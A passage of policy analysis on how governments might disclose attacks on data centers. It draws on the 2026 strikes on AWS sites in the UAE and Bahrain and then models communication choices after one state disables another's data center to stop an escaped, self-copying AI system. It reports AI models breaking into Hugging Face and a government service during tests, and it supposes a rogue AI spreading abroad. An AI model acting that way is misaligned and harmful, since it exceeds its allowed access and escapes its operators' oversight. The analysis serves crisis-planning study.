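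About 20 minutes later, AWS posted that it was investigating unspecified issues. After another half hour, it blamed a "localized power issue". The site had lost power, but AWS did not explain why until that evening, when it wrote that "objects" had struck the data center and started a fire. The fire department had shut off the electricity, and AWS was waiting for permission to turn it back on. The local authorities therefore knew about the damage well before AWS's customers did.

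Customers had already begun to report outages, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Amazon, when asked, would neither confirm nor deny that the fire was connected to the Iranian strikes, according to Oman Observer's *Amazon cloud unit flags issues at Bahrain, UAE data centers* (2026). On March 2, a second UAE zone and a site in Bahrain also failed, and AWS again blamed localized power issues.

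The second failure in the UAE was much harder for customers to overlook because AWS had designed its main storage service to survive the loss of one zone, but not two. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank told customers that a region-wide IT disruption had made its app unavailable, without directly linking this to AWS, according to a Reuters story in Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). Reuters called the UAE attack the first time military action had disrupted a major American technology company's data center.

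AWS did not mention drones until early on March 3, about a day and a half after its first notice. It said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another strike had damaged a facility nearby in Bahrain. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that this was the company's first such statement. AWS attributed the damage to "the ongoing conflict" and did not name Iran.

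In the same notice, AWS advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East. That advice would have been hard to justify if AWS had blamed a power fault. A commercial operator may want to say as little as possible, but its customers need some idea of the danger to decide whether to wait for repairs or leave.

Kahn (2026) reported that by March 9, Iran's Fars news agency had said Iran hit the Bahrain site deliberately, and Amazon had declined to comment. Nobody had seriously doubted who was responsible. The Emirati military had publicly reported that the attack on the UAE included 165 ballistic missiles and more than 540 drones.

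Amazon became less open once the first emergency had passed. Later on March 3, AWS announced that it would send further updates directly to affected customers, and it posted no more public notices about the damage for eight weeks. When drones disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March, Reuters broke the news. Amazon confirmed the disruption to AFP but did not give the location or extent of any damage, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) noted that the public status page did not list the incident as a new event.

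But Amazon could not control what its business customers told their own users. The software company Elastic had already warned of "further potential disruption" in Bahrain in a public status report, *Connectivity disruption for AWS Bahrain (me-south-1)* (2026). To hide a takedown, a host government would need the cooperation of many such companies, some of them abroad.

On April 1, Bahrain's Interior Ministry posted that firefighters were putting out a fire at a company's facility and blamed "Iranian aggression" (Virgin Radio Dubai, 2026). The ministry did not name the company, but the Financial Times identified it as Amazon, citing an unnamed source (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*).

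The next day, Iran's Revolutionary Guards openly claimed attacks on Amazon in Bahrain and on Oracle, another American technology company, in Dubai. IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* connected the claim to a threat that the Guards had made against American technology firms on March 31. Iran presented the attack as retaliation for assassinations, according to a Xinhua report in China Daily, *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). Bahrain had named the attacker but not the company, which Iran then named itself. A government's discretion about which company was hit won't achieve much if the attacker wants publicity.

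AWS updated its public status page again on April 30 to say that repairs would take several months. By then the whole Bahrain region was offline. Shivani Tanna reported for Reuters that Amazon did not immediately say whether drones had hit its facilities or nearby strikes had damaged them.

### An unconfirmed attack and a permanent loss

On July 21, after fighting between the United States and Iran resumed, the Revolutionary Guards announced that they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. Neither Amazon nor American or Bahraini officials confirmed the attack, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had already been offline for months, so customers could not check the claim by seeing whether their services had stopped.

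Iran's reasons were also unclear. TechSpot reported that Iran called the attack retaliation for an American strike on its unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant. But The Jerusalem Post, which dated the claim a day earlier, quoted a statement in which the Guards described the attack as part of an operation against radars and air defenses. When a state acts openly, the target is supposed to learn what happened and why, but Iran's announcement was not a reliable guide to either.

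The American response cannot show whether Iran's announcement provoked anyone. *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026) reports that US forces had already struck Iran on ten consecutive nights. The US military said those strikes were meant to weaken Iran's ability to attack commercial shipping.

On September 15, AWS disclosed that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. It dated the damage in Bahrain to March and April and did not mention a July attack. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported that most customers had already moved elsewhere. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. The company has not said how much data it lost or how many customers were affected, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran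 Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*.

The database company MongoDB had earlier told its users that they had no way at the time to recover data held only in Bahrain. It did so in *Impaired Cluster Operations*, posted while the April 30 notice was still AWS's latest.

On March 2, AWS expected recovery to take "at least a day". By the end of April, it expected recovery to take several months, and by mid-September, it expected never to recover some of the data. A could similarly underestimate the recovery time after a takedown that it meant to be brief. If A had announced that the damage was limited and temporary, it would look dishonest when the losses proved permanent. If it had stayed silent, news of the permanent losses could revive public interest in the cause long after the outage had left the headlines.

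### Why wartime attacks are a poor guide

The Gulf attacks are much better evidence about visibility than about retaliation. The United States and Iran were already fighting, and Iran was also hitting airports, ports and homes, so Washington would have had many other reasons to keep bombing Iran even if Amazon's data centers had not been hit. After a peacetime takedown, B's leaders would have to decide whether to begin hostilities.

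The host states and the American owner also shared the harm. The hosts had their own grievances against Iran, but they were not the main power fighting it. If a country owned and ran its own data center, a takedown there would give one government all of these grievances.

War also made attribution unusually easy. People in the Gulf could see missiles overhead and had an obvious explanation for a burning data center, yet AWS still took a day and a half to confirm it. After a peacetime takedown, most people would first assume an accident, which should help A. But journalists with no war to cover could give a mysterious failure at a major data center their full attention.

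Iran had little reason to hide, because its Revolutionary Guards wanted the companies they targeted to know who was attacking them. They threatened American technology companies in advance and later threatened Stargate UAE, a planned $30 billion AI data center in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI and several other companies. A government trying to disable a data center secretly would choose a different target and time, and it might well avoid a site that so many businesses depended on.

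### How communications technology affects secrecy

In *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure* (2018), Michael Joseph and Michael Poznansky argue that covert action is harder to hide in a country with dense communications networks, because people who see something suspicious can quickly tell others and journalists can spread the story. Leaders who expect exposure should then be less willing to act covertly. They tested this on American interventions during the Cold War and found that Washington was less likely to intervene covertly where networks were denser.

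This is only indirect evidence of how often secret operations are exposed, since leaders may overestimate the risk. It also suggests another bias in the historical record, toward operations in places where secrecy was easier, because governments may avoid covert action where they expect exposure. Countries with large AI data centers have some of the densest communications networks in the world, so A should not assume that it could keep a takedown as secret as a Cold War operation in a poor country with few telephones.

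The comparison is limited because many Cold War interventions involved weapons shipments, local allies and payments, which gave large numbers of people something to report. A takedown might involve far fewer people in B, particularly if A used a cyber operation. Modern networks would quickly spread news of a data center's failure but would not necessarily help anyone prove who was responsible. Proof may depend on specialists, as it did with Stuxnet, or on a leak from A's government.

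### When the risk of exposure makes silence a bad bet

The following figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the chance of retaliation after a takedown. Suppose B has a 5 percent chance of retaliating while the secret holds, a 40 percent chance after exposure and a 25 percent chance after an announcement. If *p* is the chance of exposure, the chance of retaliation after a silent takedown is:

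5(1 − *p*) + 40*p* = 5 + 35*p* percent

Silence is better than an announcement if 5 + 35*p* is less than 25, which means *p*, the chance of exposure, must be below 20/35, or about 57 percent. At the 40 percent calculated earlier, silence would lead to retaliation 19 percent of the time, so A should stay silent. If the chance of exposure were 70 percent, silence would lead to retaliation 29.5 percent of the time, and A should announce the takedown.

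The break-even point moves a long way if the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Retaliation if secret | Retaliation if exposed | Retaliation if announced | Silence is better if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5% | 40% | 25% | 57% |
| Silence makes B's leaders fear more attacks | 15% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| B's public is furious about the concealment | 5% | 60% | 25% | 36% |
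| A's announced reasons persuade B's public | 5% | 40% | 15% | 29% |
| A's denial after exposure reduces anger | 5% | 25% | 25% | 100% |

In the last row, exposure followed by a denial is no worse than an announcement. Silence is then the better choice unless exposure is certain, when the two are equal. The experiments on attacks against American tankers partly support this assumption, though the denial had much less effect when the evidence was overwhelming. A government that plans to rely on a denial therefore has to consider how much proof B is likely to find.

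A also needs to decide how long the secret must hold. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent every year, the chance that the secret comes out within eight years is about 57 percent. But B is less likely to retaliate for an eight-year-old outage than for one that happened last week, and both countries may have new leaders by then. Exposure in the first days or weeks, while services are still down and people are angry, matters far more than exposure in a memoir years later.

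The calculation so far treats every response as equally bad. Suppose that B never uses armed force while the secret holds, and that armed strikes make up half of its responses after exposure but only a tenth after an announcement. The chance of an armed strike is then 20 percent after exposure and 2.5 percent after an announcement. To minimize that chance, A should stay silent only if the chance of exposure is below 12.5 percent. If armed strikes instead made up a tenth of responses after exposure and half after an announcement, the chance of one would be 4 percent after exposure and 12.5 percent after an announcement, and silence would be safer even if exposure were certain.

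## Choices between silence and announcement in an AI emergency

A government that disables a foreign data center because an AI system there has escaped its operators' control can stay silent, announce the action in full, or take one of several courses in between. Copies of the system may still be running in other countries, which gives the government a reason to speak that most covert attackers lack.

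Suppose an AI system in country B has broken into computers elsewhere and started copying itself onto them. Country A's engineers trace it to a data center in B, and A disables the site overnight. By morning, A must decide what to tell B, its own citizens and everyone else.

### Why other countries may need to know

Other governments could safely remain unaware that Israel had destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007, but not knowing about an AI takedown might put them in danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six other countries each have one copy of the system, and that each has a 90 percent chance of finding its copy within a day if warned and a 50 percent chance if not. The chance that all six find their copies within a day is 53 percent with a warning (0.9⁶) and less than 2 percent without one (0.5⁶).

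AI systems have already broken into outside computers in milder incidents. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recounts one that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. Models taking a cybersecurity test had got onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, an online AI community, to complete the test. The month before, an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

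Nuclear accidents raised the same problem earlier. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union told other countries nothing until a Swedish power plant detected the fallout two days later. That September, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others if an accident on its territory could affect them. By the same logic, B should give the warning in the AI case, but it may not know about the escape or may not want to admit it.

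A can separate the warning from the admission. It could send computer security agencies a description of the copies and instructions for removing them, without mentioning the data center. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. Senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet members in a crisis over criminals using an AI model for cyberattacks. The officials found specific, practical information for the most exposed organizations more useful than broad warnings or silence.

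But the agencies will ask how A got the description, and anyone who has read about the outage in B will guess. So if A warns other countries and stays silent about the takedown, it should expect the attack to become an open secret.

### Total silence

If A says nothing and B's engineers blame a fault, B suffers no humiliation and its leaders face no public pressure. But the engineers will restore the service as fast as they can, and if the backup contains the same AI system, A would have to attack again.

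Silence can therefore be safer on the first day but more dangerous over a month. Suppose B retaliates 5 percent of the time after a silent takedown and 15 percent of the time after a private admission. If B doesn't retaliate after a silent takedown, it may unknowingly restore the dangerous system. A then carries out a second takedown, and B retaliates 40 percent of the time.

| | Retaliation for the first takedown | Chance that B restores the system | Total chance of retaliation |
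|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 5% | 60% | 5 + 95 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 28% |
| Private admission | 15% | 10% | 15 + 85 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 18% |

These figures are also invented, but the problem is real for any target that can rebuild quickly. An AI system could be restored from a backup, while Syria had no comparable way to restore its reactor.

B's engineers may instead find sabotage but no culprit. In RAND's exercises on rogue AI, the players did not know at first who had carried out the scenario's cyberattack, which killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Smith and colleagues report that uncertainty about further attacks inclined the players toward more aggressive responses and preventive action.

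Uncertainty had a different effect in the wargames that Harding and Dickson describe in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, in which American policymakers faced destructive cyberattacks. The less sure players were that a government was responsible, the more slowly and tentatively they responded. Both findings can be true, since officials may wait because they don't know whom to punish but hurry because they expect another attack. After a silent takedown, B's leaders could have both problems.

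### Neither confirming nor denying

When reporters ask whether A was responsible, A can decline to comment. The US government learned the value of declining partly from a cover story that failed in 1960. That May, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and Washington claimed that a weather research plane had strayed off course. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev then revealed that he had captured the pilot. President Eisenhower publicly took responsibility, and a summit in Paris collapsed later that month.

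In 1975, newspapers reported that the CIA had tried to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific. CIA director William Colby, recalling the U-2 incident, advised against putting the Soviets under similar pressure to respond. Washington declined to comment, and Moscow did not confront it publicly. However, Moscow had its own reasons for discretion, since the submarine was already a wreck and its loss embarrassed the Soviet navy.

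A's refusal to comment helps B's leaders a little, because they can say they are waiting for proof and A hasn't publicly dared them to respond. But they learn nothing about the escaped system or A's next move, so they remain suspicious. Refusing to comment also works best if A does it routinely. If A normally denies attacks it did not carry out, people will treat "no comment" as a confession.

### Telling B's leaders privately

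A private acknowledgement can reassure B's leaders without putting them under public pressure. A could tell them that it disabled the data center because an AI system there was copying itself abroad, that the operation is over, and where B's engineers can find the evidence.

The RAND exercises suggest how much such an explanation could matter. The players said a cyberattack by China would be an act of war, and they would need to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. All four groups wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI, set up before any emergency. But the players never had to deal with a foreign government that had attacked their country to stop a rogue AI. B's leaders would be in that position, with grounds for both anger and cooperation.

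They would feel insulted, but as in Kurizaki's model of private threats, they could hold back without losing face at home. With the payoffs used earlier, retaliation is worth −35 to them. If they half believe A's message, they expect 10 in further harm, so restraint is worth −10 and they hold back. If the message leaks, they also lose 30 in face, so restraint is worth −40 and they retaliate.

B's leaders could also leak A's apology themselves. It would be a signed confession that they could take to the United Nations or read out on television, so A might prefer to send an envoy who leaves no document behind.

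The message may also fail to reach the people who need it. In 1995, Norway told the Russian government in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated for the first time in an emergency. After a takedown, B's president might accept A's explanation while B's cyber command, unaware of it, prepared a counterattack. Players in one RAND exercise also pointed out that a rogue AI might have compromised ordinary communications. B then could not be sure that the message came from A.

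### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel that might carry such a message. Their officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries held an AI dialogue within their trade consultations for the first time. Later that month, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using the abbreviation for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's statement referred to AI incidents instead.

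The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum could matter more than the AI channel if soldiers are the first to notice a takedown.

EconoTimes reported that, by mid-November, public statements had not specified who would staff the AI channel, which incidents would count or what should follow an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical event for an attack. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) identifies mistrust as another obstacle.

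US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. In the data center example, B should therefore call A before any takedown. A might then help B shut the system down, or disable it with B's consent, and neither government would need to save face. A could also call to ask B to act. It would be a much less natural use of the channel for A to report that it had already disabled B's data center.

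A communication channel between governments doesn't help if one of them is reluctant to use it. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The two countries had a military hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not promptly warned it. Pakistan made the incident public the next day, and India admitted the mistake a day later. Pakistan did not retaliate, but a two-day delay in an AI emergency could give an AI system time to copy itself many times.

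Washington and Beijing can at least say things in private that they avoid in public. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), the September talks took place while Trump publicly rejected such guardrails. In November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Human involvement could matter after a takedown, because a private explanation can restrain a leader but not a program that retaliates automatically.

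The agreement covers only two countries. If the data center stands in a third, A will need another way to reach its leaders.

### An agreed public account

A and B could agree on what to tell the public. B might announce that it found a dangerous fault in an AI system and shut the system down, while A says nothing. B then looks responsible instead of defeated. Its leaders also have a reason not to retaliate openly, because they would have to explain why. In return, A could ask B to help find the remaining copies.

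President Kennedy made a comparable arrangement in 1962, when he privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey as the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, on condition that Moscow keep the promise secret. This helped end the crisis, and the secret held for years. But Kennedy was making a concession, not admitting an attack, and neither government had to explain an outage to thousands of customers.

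The governments would have trouble agreeing on a story before the company makes its own statement. Amazon posted its first notice about 20 minutes after the 2026 attack in the United Arab Emirates. If the company has already blamed a power fault, B's announcement will contradict it. The company's engineers may also know that nobody in B switched anything off. Each government could later expose the other, so the arrangement lasts only as long as both want it to.

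Even a successful cover story deceives citizens. If B's voters think their leaders stopped a dangerous system, they cannot judge them for letting it escape. A's voters cannot decide whether their government was right to attack another country. Confidential briefings would give legislators a chance to object, but the people who had been put at risk would still have none.

The story could also mislead other countries about safety. In 1975, an accident at the Leningrad nuclear power plant exposed weaknesses in a type of reactor that the Soviet Union later used at Chernobyl. Secrecy kept many operators of similar reactors from learning about it. If B falsely announces that it shut the AI system down itself, other developers may conclude that B's off switch worked, and they might copy a safeguard that had failed.

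A and B can avoid the worst of this by leaving things out instead of inventing them. B could truthfully say that the system was dangerous, that B's controls had failed and that the system is now off. It could publish the technical findings and decline to discuss how the shutdown happened. Citizens would still not know about A's part, and reporters would probably ask about the shutdown. But other developers could learn from the failure, and B's leaders would have less to retract if the rest came out.

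### Delayed disclosure

Computer security researchers often tell a company privately about a flaw and publish the details after a deadline, commonly 90 days, to give the company time to fix it. A could adapt this practice by warning other countries about the copies at once and disclosing its own role later, on an agreed date or once B and other countries have removed the copies.

Delay gives B's leaders time to calm down and prepare an explanation. By the time the public learns who was responsible, the service may be working again, and B can say it handled the emergency well. But delay makes B's leaders less suspicious only if A tells them the truth at the start, because otherwise they spend the three months investigating A.

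The deadline may also fall at a bad time, such as the week before an election in B or during an unrelated border dispute. A may have a new government by then, which may see no benefit in confessing. If A misses the deadline, B's leaders will doubt its other promises. If the news leaked early, A would be caught hiding an attack, although a signed agreement to disclose it would be some evidence of good faith.

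### Announcing alone or with other states

A public announcement is the quickest way to warn countries that A cannot reach privately, along with companies and individuals who may be running copies. The public can also do harm in such an emergency. Players in two of the RAND exercises wanted plans for communicating with citizens. Some thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. If A announces the takedown, it should say exactly what people should and should not do.

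B's leaders lose the most face from an announcement, because everyone learns that they lost control of an AI system and that a foreign government attacked their country. An announcement by A alone also looks self-serving. Other countries could check the evidence and present it with A, and B might be less suspicious if it trusted one of them. Quek and Johnston found that Chinese citizens would accept a concession made through United Nations mediation, which gives some reason to think that B's leaders could yield to an international body more easily than to A.

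But B would probably see a joint statement by A and its military allies as evidence of a coordinated campaign. Consulting other governments also takes time and increases the risk of a leak. A could shorten the process by announcing the danger first and letting other countries endorse the evidence later.

### Three versions of the emergency

The best choice depends heavily on what B's leaders knew before the takedown.

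If B's leaders *knew that they had lost control*, they have something to hide, as Assad did when Israel destroyed his undeclared reactor. They may even be relieved. An agreed account would spare them from explaining why they hadn't warned anyone, so they would have a strong interest in keeping to it. The main danger is that they believed they were about to solve the problem. If their engineers were an hour from shutting the system down, they may see the takedown as a needless humiliation.

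If they *did not know*, they first hear of the danger from the government that has just attacked them. In the European exercises, officials had no trustworthy way to assess the AI model's risks and had to rely on the developer's possibly biased assessment. B's leaders could face the same problem, and the developer would have an incentive to insist that its system was safe. A should therefore give B's leaders evidence that independent engineers can check. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, Sarah Kreps argues that the long period of technological ambiguity before artificial general intelligence increases the risk of miscalculation. Silence would prolong that ambiguity, and B might switch the system back on.

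If B's leaders *deny any danger* and regard the AI system as a national project, A's explanation will sound like an excuse. Shamir and colleagues report that the government in their scenario had publicly backed and funded the developer, so acting against the company meant admitting failure. B's leaders would have the same reason to defend their project, and they would also have reason to expect sabotage from a rival. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, starts from a simple game between the United States and China. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other whatever its rival does, so both choose sabotage. A government that sees the AI race this way has little reason to believe that A acted for everyone's safety.

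A and B then cannot agree on an account, because B would have to admit a danger that it denies. A's best option is probably to make no public claim, tell B's leaders through an intermediary that the operation is over, and send other countries the technical warning. If copies are spreading and other governments ignore an anonymous warning, A may have to announce the takedown, even though this makes retaliation more likely.

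All the choices in the table are inferences, because nobody has observed or tested the response to a takedown of an escaped AI system. The last column gives the nearest evidence.

| What B's leaders believe | Least escalatory choice if no copies remain | If copies are spreading | Likeliest failure | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They had lost control | An agreed account that omits A's role | The same, with B warning other countries | An engineer or official leaks the truth | Syria's silence in 2007, though Syria was weaker than Israel |
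| The system was safe, but they are open to evidence | Private acknowledgement with evidence | The same, plus an immediate technical warning and later disclosure of A's role | The developer persuades them that A is lying | RAND players' wish to cooperate with China against a rogue AI |
| The system was safe, and A attacked a national project | No public claim, and a message through an intermediary | A technical warning, then a joint announcement if the warning fails | B treats the emergency as a pretext for sabotage | Experiments on denial, which did not test silence |

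None of the players in the RAND exercises had to decide what to say after disabling another country's data center. Researchers could add that decision fairly easily, since each run takes two hours. One group could play A and choose what to tell B, while another played B and received only that information. Researchers could test all three versions by varying whether B's players knew about the escape.

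A may not know which version it is facing. B's leaders could claim ignorance to avoid blame, or deny the danger in public while asking for help in private. This is a reason for A to start with a private message, unless copies are spreading too fast to wait. A can still agree on an account with B or make an announcement the next day, but it cannot withdraw an announcement after learning that B would have cooperated.
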